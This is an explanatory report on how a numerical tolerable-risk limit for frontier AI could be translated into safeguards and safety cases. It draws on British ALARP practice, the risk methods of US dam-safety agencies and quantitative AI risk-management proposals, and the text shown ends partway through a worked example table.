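# Translating a tolerable AI risk level into required safeguards and safety cases

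## Risk limits, safeguards and safety cases

A tolerable risk is one that society lives with for the sake of a benefit, on the understanding that someone keeps it under review and reduces it where practicable. Dams, chemical plants, nuclear power stations and airliners all carry such risks. Since the 1960s, regulators and owners in several countries have put numbers on the risk they will tolerate. Engineers can use these numbers to work out which repairs, barriers and procedures a particular installation needs, and then explain in a document called a safety case why the installation is safe enough.

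Frontier AI usually means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in use. In 2024, sixteen companies promised to state what level of severe risk from such models they would find intolerable, and to stay below it. Nobody has settled how to derive a particular set of safeguards from such a limit. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from older industries.

### Probability, severity and time

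The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, distinguishes a hazard from a risk. In an example from HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff, water on a staircase is a hazard because someone could slip on it. The risk is the likelihood that someone slips, together with how badly they would be hurt. ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk more broadly as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including welcome effects. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard that defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. A numerical limit on risk to life needs this narrower definition.

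A risk limit also needs a time period. A worker who runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of death every year for forty years has about a 4 per cent chance of dying from it. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD gives the example of the US limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing, which is one in a billion per hour. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year (an invented figure), that comes to three in a million a year. The unit is less obvious for AI. Ten models that are each just within a yearly limit could together carry nearly ten times the risk, so it matters whether the limit applies to a model, a company or the whole industry.

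A safeguard is any measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm. Safeguards for an AI model include training it to refuse dangerous requests, using a classifier (a second program that screens what users ask and what the model answers), monitoring, and restricting access. Inherent risk is the estimated risk without safeguards, and residual risk is what remains with them in place. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without safeguards would create a one in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and that the tolerable level is one in 100,000. The safeguards must then reduce the risk by a factor of 100. This ratio of inherent to tolerable risk is called the risk reduction factor, and its accuracy depends on the estimate of inherent risk. If the true inherent risk is one in 100, safeguards that achieve the planned hundredfold reduction leave a residual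 risk of one in 10,000, which is ten times the tolerable level.

Some limits apply to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as a world where competing models are already available. Dam engineers similarly exclude flood damage that would have happened even if the dam had held.

### The three regions and ALARP

Much of today's thinking about tolerable risk is based on the framework in HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which took a method HSE had first published for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended it to all work activities. The framework divides risks into three regions. HSE rules out activities in the top, "unacceptable" region whatever their benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue the activity. Risks in the bottom, "broadly acceptable" region are comparable to those that people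 treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE does not usually require further action to reduce them.

The tolerable region lies between them. People put up with these risks to secure benefits such as employment or an electricity supply. In return, they expect a proper assessment based on the best available scientific evidence, a residual risk that is as low as reasonably practicable, and periodic review. HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". A risk can be tolerable to society as a whole even if some of the people who bear it would never have agreed to it.

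For risk of death, HSE sets the upper boundary at one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 a year for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. The lower boundary is one in a million a year for both groups. These are guidelines, and HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate in British construction was about one in 21,000, well below the limit for workers. HSE can also act on risks below the lower boundary. The public's yearly risk of death from gas was about one in 1.5 million, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants.

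Most of the pressure for safety therefore comes from the duty that applies below the upper limit. The owner of a risk must keep reducing it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test dates from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not.

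This is a cost-benefit analysis weighted in favour of safety. Suppose a safety valve costs £3 million and would prevent harm worth £2 million (both figures invented). The valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the owner may still have to fit it. The larger the risk, the greater the disproportion HSE expects the owner to bear, though there is no formula for when a disproportion becomes "gross". In most cases inspectors compare the owner's precautions with recognised good practice instead of doing the calculation. Where a technology is too new to have recognised good practice, they work from first principles and weigh risk against sacrifice directly. Frontier AI is close to that situation because, as Ziosi and colleagues find, there is a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about it.

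The framework is still in force. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

### Individual and societal risk

The limits of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 apply to individual risk, which is the yearly chance that a particular person, usually the most exposed one, dies from the hazard. Societal risk concerns accidents that kill many people at once. Two hypothetical factories show why regulators need both measures. Each factory exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of one in 100,000. At the first, deaths would occur one at a time, about once a century on average. At the second, the only possible accident is an explosion that would kill all 1,000 neighbours together. Individual risk and the long-run average number of deaths are the same at both factories, but only the second could cause a catastrophe.

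Societies react more strongly to one accident that kills many people than to many small accidents that together kill as many. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), a chapter of the US federal dam agencies' manual on risk, contrasts road deaths with air crashes. More than 100 people may die on American roads in a day, and most of the country hears nothing about it. An airliner crash that killed as many would be international news, and legislation usually follows when large accidents happen more often than the public will tolerate. Societal risk limits therefore set a lower tolerable frequency for accidents that would kill more people.

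Part of that fall in tolerable frequency just keeps the average number of deaths per year from rising with the toll. HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. At that frequency, an accident that kills 50 people causes an average of one death a century, and one that kills 5,000 causes an average of one death a year. A limit that falls in proportion to the toll holds that average constant, and a limit that falls faster reflects a further aversion to catastrophe.

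The 50-death criterion came from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risks, and ministers judged them to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, so an AI developer cannot simply adopt the figure. The procedure could carry over, with elected politicians examining a specific risk estimate and deciding whether it is tolerable.

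### What a safety case is

Developers use a safety case to show that a system meets the risk limit. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and they have since spread to fields as different as healthcare and high-rise buildings. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The developer must explain why the tests passed and standards followed show that the system is safe enough, not just list them.

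Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch an example for an AI model that anyone with a free account can use. Condensed to three lines, it runs as follows, with a figure that is only illustrative:

- Claim: the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year.
- Argument: to cause such an event the model would need at least one of a list of dangerous abilities, and it has none of them.
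- Evidence: the experts' report behind the list, the results of tests for each ability, a report from outside specialists who tried to draw the abilities out, and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise them.

The safety case depends mostly on the middle line. Even if every test result is accurate, the claim could be false because the experts left an ability off the list or because a model below the tested levels could do serious harm in some other way. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI template for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument to connect them. They also object that AI researchers tend to write safety cases for the moment of release, whereas in the older industries the case begins with the first design decisions and lasts until the system goes out of service.

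A safety case can also support the conclusion that a system is not yet safe enough. At the US Bureau of Reclamation and the US Army Corps of Engineers, a dam's safety case may recommend further work or none. The agencies warn that the decision should never rest on numerical estimates alone. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. Most practitioners think they do, while critics say they give false assurance because a sound case is very hard to write and hard to review.

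### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm, like the one in the example claim above. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives another form, which limits marginal risk. For example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

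A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's policy, which sets such a threshold at the ability to coach a non-expert through producing and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The policy contains no explicit figure for how much risk the company would accept.

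To estimate risk from a model's capabilities, a developer also needs to know how many people would attempt the harmful act, how many of them already have other means, and how often the attempts would succeed. Testing the model can't establish these facts. The same model poses a different risk when the whole public can use it than when only a few hundred vetted researchers can. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled and capability thresholds easier to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions.

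Translating a tolerable AI risk level into required safeguards and safety cases is difficult, as several participants said at a meeting that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held during the AI Action Summit in France. Some doubted that the nuclear and aviation precedents fit a general-purpose technology with little accident data. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds.

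### The Seoul commitments and the missing step

Companies made their main public promise about thresholds at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. More organisations had joined the UK government's list by February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations also agreed at the summit to develop shared risk thresholds.

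The commitments are voluntary. In AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated" and to explain how it will choose safeguards to keep risks within them. It also agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges that residual risk would stay below the thresholds, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguards can achieve that.

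The text does not define "adequately", and it lets a company express its thresholds as capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, settings of use or other factors. A company with a numerical threshold can compare its residual risk with the number, if it can estimate that risk. A company with a capability threshold cannot judge its safeguards this way. Monitoring and restricted access may make harm far less likely, but the model keeps its abilities and remains above the threshold, so the company needs another standard for when its safeguards are enough. The commitments also contain no counterpart to ALARP, so a company just below its threshold has not promised to reduce the risk further.

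Different sets of safeguards can meet the same numerical risk limit. A hundredfold reduction could come from one classifier that stops 99 attacks in 100, or from two safeguards that each stop nine in ten (these figures are also invented). The two safeguards achieve that reduction only if they fail independently, but a trick that defeats one may well defeat the other.

There are four main views on how to supply the missing step. The first is that developers should start from a stated numerical risk limit, estimate the inherent risk, and use the two to work out how strong the safeguards must be. The second, which is close to what many developers already do, is to decide in advance which safeguards go with each capability threshold, since testers can measure abilities more reliably than anyone can estimate risk. The third, which Feakins and colleagues take from the safety-assurance tradition,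 is that developers should argue case by case, with evidence from the system's whole life, that its residual risk is acceptable in its particular setting. The fourth is that nobody can yet apply the method to frontier AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) supports this position, as it considers current safeguards and understanding of how models work far from sufficient for the risks of future powerful systems.

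## How dam-safety agencies turn a risk limit into engineering decisions

Two American agencies routinely turn a stated risk limit into a particular set of safeguards, the step missing from the Seoul commitments. In the western states, the US Bureau of Reclamation is responsible for 360 storage dams and dikes whose failure could kill people or cause serious damage. The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) ranks more than 300 dams by urgency, according to the USACE web page *Program Activities*, archived in 2016. Engineers at both agencies estimate how likely each dam is to fail and how many people would die. They compare the results with numerical limits, then recommend what to repair and in what order.

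In the late 1970s, American agencies relied mainly on broad hazard classes. A dam whose failure might kill a handful of people fell into the same class as one whose failure might kill several thousand. The Bureau of Reclamation's dam safety programme followed the collapse of its Teton Dam in 1976, and the bureau began to apply risk guidelines in the early 1990s. *Introduction to Risk Informed Decision Making* (2020), a manual from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, recounts how five federal agencies later worked out common guidance, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency published in 2015. Each agency can still set its own procedures, and the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers differ on several points.

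### The limits and where they came from

USACE and Reclamation both use a limit of one in 10,000 per year for the chance that a dam fails. In its dam-safety regulation, USACE (2014) applies the same limit to individual risk, the chance that a dam failure kills the most exposed person. Individual risk can be lower than the chance of failure, because that person may be away when the dam fails or may escape the flood. Reclamation uses the chance of failure as its measure of individual risk too, which in effect assumes that the person is always in the flood's path and never survives.

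The figure matches HSE's limit for members of the public, and dam organisations in Australia and Canada also use it. In its 2019 chapter with the Corps, the Bureau of Reclamation says the limit was first used for infrastructure when HSE regulated offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988.

The limit is also close to the rate at which dams have failed. One study of American records from the mid-1980s found about 1.4 failures for every 10,000 dam-years, where a dam-year is one dam operating for one year. Another found 2.6, or 1.1 among dams that had survived their first five years. Two studies from 1998 put the rate for dams past that age at about 0.8. The older records include dams that no engineer designed and are weighted heavily toward small earth dams in the eastern states. A dam at the limit is therefore roughly as safe as an ordinary dam of the past. If 360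 dams were all exactly at the limit, one would fail about every 28 years on average.

The Bureau of Reclamation's current *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) add a justification for readers with no background in decision science. About nine in 1,000 US residents died in 2019 from all causes. That is 90 times the limit of one in 10,000 a year, so living below a dam that just meets the limit adds little to an average person's risk. The average includes the very old, and the dam increases a child's risk by a much larger proportion. Even so, the 2019 chapter shows that the limit is below the American death rate at every age.

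A stricter limit applies to dams that could kill more than ten people. The annual probability of failure multiplied by the expected number of deaths should not exceed 0.001, or an average of one death in 1,000 years. For ten deaths, this again gives a maximum probability of one in 10,000 per year. The maximum is one in 100,000 for 100 deaths and one in a million for 1,000. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the limit is a straight line that slopes downwards. The maximum probability falls exactly in proportion to the increase in deaths, so the limit gives no extra weight to larger disasters. It is still stricter than HSE's criterion for major industrial sites. For an accident that kills 50 people, the dam agencies' limit is one in 50,000 per year, a tenth of the frequency at which HSE's criterion begins to apply.

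The Australian National Committee on Large Dams published a line of this kind in 1994, and both American agencies later adopted guidelines similar to those of the dam regulator in New South Wales. Reclamation cares more about the principle that dams able to cause mass casualties should meet a higher standard, and does not claim that the line's slope is exactly right.

The line is hard to apply at its far end, where the probabilities are so small that engineers have little confidence in their estimates. The Australian committee first cut the line off at a probability of one in a million, then raised the cutoff to one in 100,000 in 2003. It argued that nobody could realistically assure lower risks for many old dams, and that the only alternative was to abandon them. Reclamation and the Corps instead set apart dams with a failure probability below one in a million and more than 1,000 potential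 deaths. For these dams, they weighed the costs and benefits of each further safety measure under ALARP, and involved the public where the stakes were large. They rejected a rule exempting such dams from review. They also rejected a rule prohibiting them whatever their probability of failure, because it could have closed dams of great value.

Reclamation dropped the special region in 2022. Its limit now flattens at a one-in-a-million annual chance of failure, because the bureau did not want dams below that level to compete for funding with dams far more likely to fail. A dam that threatens 10,000 people can therefore meet the limit with an average of 0.01 deaths a year, ten times what the sloping line would allow. The bureau now applies ALARP everywhere on the chart and expects more from its engineers as the potential death toll rises.

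USACE kept a version of the special region. Its *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022) required close scrutiny of any case with an average death toll of 1,000 or more and a probability of one in a million or less. That bulletin expired in October 2024. The 2014 regulation appears to be still in force, since USACE's *Spillway Inspection Instructions* (2026) cites it.

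### Listing the ways a dam could fail

Engineers break a dam's total risk down into failure modes, specific chains of events that end with the reservoir escaping, because they can't tell from the total which part of the dam to repair. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Potential Failure Mode Analysis* (2019) sets out the procedure and calls it arguably the most important step in the analysis, because a poor list of failure modes can make the rest misleading.

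The team begins with the dam's records, including its geology, design, construction and past performance. Construction photographs are often especially useful. Several members inspect the site and ask the operators how they handle floods and where they think the dam is weak. An experienced engineer then leads a meeting at which the team proposes failure modes. Members have to think beyond the standard engineering calculations, because some of the most serious dangers come from equipment malfunctions or operator error. They also do not rely on the list from the last review. The team then sets aside the modes that would add little to the risk and records its reasons. The analysis can cover only the failure modes the team thinks of. The Corps deals with deliberate attacks through a separate security programme.

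A phrase such as "dam overtopping due to gate failure" is too vague to analyse. The team has to describe what starts the failure, each step that follows, and the resulting breach. In the manual's full version of this example, a large flood reaches a dam that has one automated spillway gate and three that are not. A communications fault disables the switch that limits the automated gate, as happened in 1994. The gate opens fully, and the water destroys the access road before an operator can reach the controls. One gate cannot release the whole flood, so water runs over the dam and erodes it down to the level of the stream. A description this detailed also helps engineers find safeguards to consider, such as a second access road or remote controls for the other gates.

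For each serious failure mode, the team lists the facts that make it more likely and those that make it less likely. One of the manual's examples is internal erosion, in which water seeping through an earth dam carries soil away until it opens a channel. The reservoir in the example has come within nine feet of its full level but has never reached it, which makes failure more likely because most dams that fail do so when the water reaches a level for the first time. Failure is less likely because only about ten gallons a minute seep out, and that flow is unlikely to start erosion. The dam's dense, clay-like core is on both lists because it resists erosion but is firm enough to hold a channel open if one forms.

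### From a failure mode to a number

Engineers use an event tree to turn the description into a probability. The first branch carries the yearly probability of the event that starts the failure. Each later branch carries the probability of the next step, given that all the earlier steps have happened. The yearly probability of failure is their product:

P(failure) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ given E₁) × … × P(Eₙ given all earlier events)

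For floods and earthquakes, the engineers divide the possible loads into ranges, work through the tree for each range and add up the results.

The figures in this example are invented. An earth dam stands above a small town, and its failure by internal erosion would kill ten people. Engineers propose adding a filter, a layer of sand and gravel that lets water through but holds the soil back.

| | Existing dam | With new filter |
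|---|---|---|
| Erosion starts | 0.01 per year | 0.01 per year |
| Erosion continues | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Erosion progresses to an open channel | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Nobody stops it in time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Probability of failure** | **1.5 in 10,000 per year** | **7.5 in a million per year** |
| **Average deaths** | **0.0015 per year** | **0.000075 per year** |

The existing dam's risk is 50 per cent above both limits. Reducing it by a factor of 1.5 would bring it down to the limits. The filter reduces it by a factor of 20, to about one-thirteenth of each limit.

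The Bureau of Reclamation has generally aimed for major repairs to reduce risk to a tenth of the limit. Here that means a failure probability of one in 100,000 and an average of 0.0001 deaths a year, which the filter achieves. The margin allows for new housing downstream, higher estimates of future floods and earthquakes, and changes in engineering knowledge. In 2022 the bureau called the tenfold margin a past rule of thumb that may not be necessary or achievable in every case. It now asks for repairs that bring the risk "comfortably below" the limit. If another tenfold reduction would more than double the cost, the bureau may accept a smaller margin and spend the money on other dams.

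Other safeguards would change other parts of the calculation. If better monitoring halved the chance that nobody stops the erosion in time, the probability of failure would fall to 7.5 in 100,000, just under the limit of one in 10,000 but far short of the tenfold margin. A warning system that halved the number of deaths would bring the average to 0.00075 deaths a year, which meets the societal limit. But it would not make the dam less likely to fail, so the probability of failure would still be over its limit.

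The limits apply to the whole dam, so engineers usually add the probabilities of all its failure modes. If the example dam's other failure modes had a combined probability of five in 100,000, also an invented figure, the total after the repair would be 5.75 in 100,000. The dam would meet the limit without reaching the tenfold margin, and a better filter would reduce the total only slightly. Simple addition counts some failures twice when two modes can occur together, but this rarely affects the decision.

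Most of the probabilities in a real event tree come from expert judgement. Specialists estimate flood and earthquake probabilities separately, using published procedures. For the dam's response, the team usually starts from a probability of 0.5 or a historical frequency, then adjusts it up or down based on the facts it has listed. The meeting leader challenges unreasonable estimates and can halt the analysis if the team keeps misreading the evidence.

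Some critics say this relies too heavily on fallible judgement, and others say cognitive biases can skew the results. Reclamation replies that its experts are judging simple physical events, and that an error of a factor of two or three should have little practical effect on its decisions. That defence is weaker for dams near the limit. If the estimate for the unrepaired dam in the example were off by a factor of two either way, its failure probability could be anywhere from 0.75 to 3 in 10,000, so it could be above or below the limit. The repaired dam would still be well below the limit with the same error.

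Estimates of the death toll are based on more direct evidence. Reclamation's usual method estimates fatality rates from flood severity and warning time, using about 60 past cases that span a century. None of these cases involved the sudden flooding of a very large city, so engineers sometimes add computer simulations.

### Comparing failure modes on a chart

The agencies plot their results with the number of deaths on the horizontal axis and the yearly probability on the vertical axis. An f-N chart has a point for each failure mode and another for the dam's total risk. An F-N chart uses a curve to show the probability of N or more deaths from all failure modes together.

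In its 2019 chapter, the Bureau of Reclamation compares the two charts for a dam with three failure modes. The first mode has a probability of 3.1 in 10,000 and appears on the f-N chart at 43 deaths. This is an average, and no version of the failure would actually kill 43 people. The more likely paths kill 34 and the less likely ones kill 225. The f-N chart makes it clear that this mode contributes most to the total risk and is the first candidate for repair. The F-N chart gives a better picture of how bad a failure could be, as these selected points from its curve show:

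| Number of deaths | Estimated yearly probability of at least this many | Societal limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 41 in 100,000 | 6.7 in 100,000 |
| 34 | 37 in 100,000 | 2.9 in 100,000 |
| 125 | 5.5 in 100,000 | 0.8 in 100,000 |
| 225 | 1.4 in 100,000 | 0.44 in 100,000 |

The last column is 0.001 divided by the number of deaths. The dam exceeds the limit at every point, and by the most at 34 deaths, where its risk is nearly 13 times the limit.

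Reclamation uses only the f-N chart, which its decision-makers find easier to understand, and thinks the other chart adds no information. The Corps uses both. This example supports using both, because a reader who saw only the average of 43 deaths would not know that the same failure mode could kill 225 people.

### Confidence and the dam safety case

Before they recommend anything, the engineers also judge how far they trust the estimate. Reclamation separates uncertainty from confidence. Uncertainty is the range within which the true value could lie. Confidence is high if new information would be unlikely to change the result in a way that matters for the decision. A very uncertain estimate can therefore still earn high confidence, provided that its whole range lies on one side of the limit. The 2019 chapter combines risk and confidence in a table, shown here in condensed form:

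| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk above the limit** | Second priority: collect data, carry out studies and estimate the risk again | First priority: work out how to reduce the risk and identify interim measures |
| **Risk below the limit** | Third priority: take no action, or carry out studies to raise confidence | Fourth priority: take no action, or adopt sensible low-cost measures |

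When the risk seems high but confidence in the estimate is low, the agencies usually pay for drilling, surveys or new calculations before they pay for construction. These studies may show that a costly repair is unnecessary, or give the engineers a stronger argument for it.

The team sets out its recommendation in the dam safety case. Reclamation's version covers the engineering evidence, the estimated probabilities and the confidence in the overall risk assessment. The case has to reconcile the risk estimates with the dam's design, construction, condition and behaviour. It can justify leaving a dam alone for now even though its estimated risk is above the limit, or repairing one whose estimated risk is below it.

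At Reclamation, the technical team proposes a decision and senior officials accept or reject it, so the bureau wants the case to be "definitive, rather than balanced". A case that argues for one conclusion needs critical review. Under the procedure in the 2019 chapter, an independent group reviews the draft analysis and the safety case, and may add options or revise the proposed actions. The case is complete only when the agency has decided what to do. For major repairs, USACE also normally requires a review by outside experts.

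Both agencies say their limits are guidelines and were never meant as strict criteria. They treat a dam just above the limit much like one just below it. They call their decisions risk-informed, meaning that officials compare the estimated risk with the limit but also consider the strength of the safety case, their confidence in the estimate, the cost of further work and the chance that it will succeed. In a risk-based decision, the comparison alone determines the outcome.

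The two agencies describe the limit differently. Reclamation avoids the term "tolerable risk" and makes no claim about what society should accept. It says only that the justification for action increases above the limit and decreases below it. The Corps adopted HSE's terms and treats risks above the limit as unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances. In its 2022 bulletin, the Corps allows an exception where a dam's benefits are large and further risk reduction is not justified or feasible. For a risk to count as tolerable, the Corps also expects the people downstream to know about it and the owner to monitor the dam properly. It considers a risk unacceptable if nobody is making progress on it.

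The agencies also apply ALARP in their own ways. The Corps uses it to decide how far below the limit to go, and holds that none of its dams belongs in HSE's "broadly acceptable" region. Reclamation uses it after the safety case is complete, to look again for worthwhile measures that the case did not require. This is looser than the British legal duty, which includes a test of gross disproportion. Reclamation notes that the relationship between ALARP and American liability law is unsettled, but it rules out extreme cases, such as rebuilding an entire spillway to cut the probability of failure from two in ten million to one in ten million.

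An owner could also misuse a numerical limit to justify cheaper designs. Reclamation forbids its engineers from removing a standard safety feature just to save money, even if the estimated risk would stay below the limit. The Corps's 2022 bulletin is more flexible and allows designs to be stricter or less strict than the usual standard based on a risk assessment, but departures from mandatory standards need written reasons and senior approval.

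### Interim measures and the order of repairs

A major repair can take years to study, fund and build, so the agencies use interim measures to reduce the risk to people downstream in the meantime. Reclamation lists these measures roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive and effective. The list starts with public information, emergency exercises and closer monitoring, continues with stockpiles of repair material and temporary structural work, and ends with changes to the dam's operation and restrictions on the reservoir's level.

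Lowering the reservoir reduces the water pressure on the dam and the amount of water that could escape. If it cut the yearly chance that erosion starts in the earlier example from 0.01 to 0.004 (also an invented figure), the probability of failure would fall from 1.5 in 10,000 to 0.6 in 10,000. The owner would also lose some of the water supply, electricity or recreation that the dam provides. At Reclamation, senior leaders make this decision and weigh such losses against the short-term benefit, unless the dam is deteriorating so fast that someone has to act at once. Interim measures need not bring the risk below the limit, and Reclamation will adopt a useful one even if its effect is too small to measure. The Corps is stricter and holds that the loss of a dam's benefits should not override the need to reduce the risk to life.

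Neither agency can repair every dam at once, so each sorts its dams into five classes of urgency. Their systems resemble this joint federal scheme:

| Urgency | Condition of the dam | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Failure is under way, or the risk is extremely high | Act immediately and inform the people who may be affected |
| High | Risk is high with high confidence, or very high with less confidence | Adopt interim measures and speed up work on a lasting repair |
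| Moderate | Risk is moderate to high | Adopt interim measures and give priority to further studies |
| Low to moderate | Risk is low to moderate, or low but might rise after further study | Continue routine care and schedule any studies |
| None | Risk is low and unlikely to change | Continue routine care |

The Corps first screened all its dams quickly, aiming to find the most dangerous ones with little chance of missing any. It put a dam in the safest class only after engineers had fully evaluated it. Dams then wait in separate queues for an investigation, a repair study and construction money, and a newly discovered danger can move a dam ahead of others. The Corps inspects every dam at least every five years, and at least every ten years it reviews the failure modes and risks of those that could do serious harm. It can change a dam's class after an inspection or an incident.

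Reclamation assigns its rating after using the safety case to decide whether action is needed, so the rating affects only the order of the work. Other things being equal, a dam gets higher priority if a single failure mode accounts for most of its risk, if that failure could happen in normal operation, or if the repair is cheap and easy.

USACE explains the use of both limits and rankings by two principles, equity and efficiency. Equity requires a limit that protects everyone, even where the repair would fail an economic test. Efficiency requires the agency to reduce as much risk as it can with the money available. The two can conflict. If repairing the most dangerous dam would use up the money for several others and reduce risk by less, the agencies may repair the others first. People below the most dangerous dam then rely on interim measures for longer.

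While a dam is in one of the three most urgent classes, the Corps also prohibits any new allocation of water storage that would raise the dam's normal reservoir level.

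## The view that safeguards should be derived from a stated number

The dam agencies begin with a limit on risk to life and work out what each dam needs to meet it. On the first of the four views, AI developers should do the same, with a limit set by a regulator or, if no regulator has set one, by the developer. Koessler and colleagues made an early case for this in 2024. SaferAI, a research organisation that also rates AI developers' risk management, has since worked out much of the method, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applied it to cybercrime.

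### What a stated number adds

A developer that pairs a capability threshold with a set of safeguards has already accepted some level of risk, whether or not anyone has written it down. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI gives an example based on conversations its staff often have. One person thinks a capability level is too dangerous because, even with the planned safeguards, it is quite likely to lead to more than a million deaths. The other puts the chance at about 5 per cent and considers that acceptable, since it would be hard to go much lower and holding back has its own risks. They disagree about how likely the disaster is and about how much risk is worth taking, and no test of the model can settle the second question. When a policy states only a capability threshold, people outside the company cannot see the 5 per cent, so they cannot object to it. *A Frontier AI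 Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which sets out SaferAI's approach, found that no AI developer had explicitly stated its risk tolerance.

Koessler and colleagues add that the limit should be set before the risk is estimated. A company that has just built an expensive model has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable, whatever the estimate. A limit fixed in advance makes that harder, though they concede that it also gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate. As one remedy, they suggest having different assessors estimate different steps towards the harm, such as obtaining a pathogen and releasing it.

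A number also lets people compare thresholds. Amazon's cyber threshold refers to "material uplift" for an attacker and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift", while that of the start-up Magic specifies at least a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), who give these examples in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argue independently of SaferAI that thresholds should be quantitative so that people can tell when a model is approaching them. A single company's thresholds for different dangers may also unintentionally represent very different levels of risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that a common unit, such as expected deaths, would reveal this and help the company spread its safety spending consistently.

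Two models released in April 2026 show how far companies' policies can diverge. Anterola and colleagues compare the models' results on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten tries. OpenAI classed the model as "High" under its policy and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten tries, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold at the time, so the result did not trigger any requirements under it. A shared capability threshold would also have covered both models, so the case supports common thresholds more clearly than numerical ones.

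The most practical argument is that a developer can use a stated number to judge when its safeguards are strong enough. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies setting capability thresholds have mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm, and have neglected how likely that is. This can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have good defences. A limit on risk also lets the developer choose its safeguards and replace today's methods as better ones appear. However, the regulator then has a harder job, since it must check the developer's risk estimates and may need to make its own.

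Poor estimates can still be useful if they lead to better ones. SaferAI cites nuclear power, where the first probabilistic estimates were weak, but publishing them exposed the methods to criticism, and engineers came to understand far more about how reactors could fail. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage does not rise, its builders know that something is wrong. A prediction of "significant" harm is much harder to refute. This kind of correction suits cybercrime, which causes losses every year, but it is much less help with an event that should happen less than once in 100,000 years.

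### From the limit to the safeguards

Campos and colleagues describe a series of steps from the limit to measurements a developer can make. The table applies these steps to an example with invented figures, in which a developer wants to release a model that could help a terrorist group plan an attack that kills 1,000 people.

| Step | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Risk threshold | 1 in 100,000 per year for an event that kills 1,000 people |
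| Scenario | A group asks the model for help at each stage of planning an attack |
| Risk model | 20 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, give an inherent risk of 1 in 500 per year |
| Required risk reduction factor | 1/500 ÷ 1/100,000 = 200 |
| Safeguards | A classifier and account monitoring, which work independently and each stop 95 per cent of attempts |
| Risk reduction achieved | 1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.05) = 400 |
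| Residual risk | 1/500 ÷ 400 = 5 in a million per year |
| Indicators to measure | The model's score on tests of relevant skills, and the share of trial attacks that get past each safeguard |

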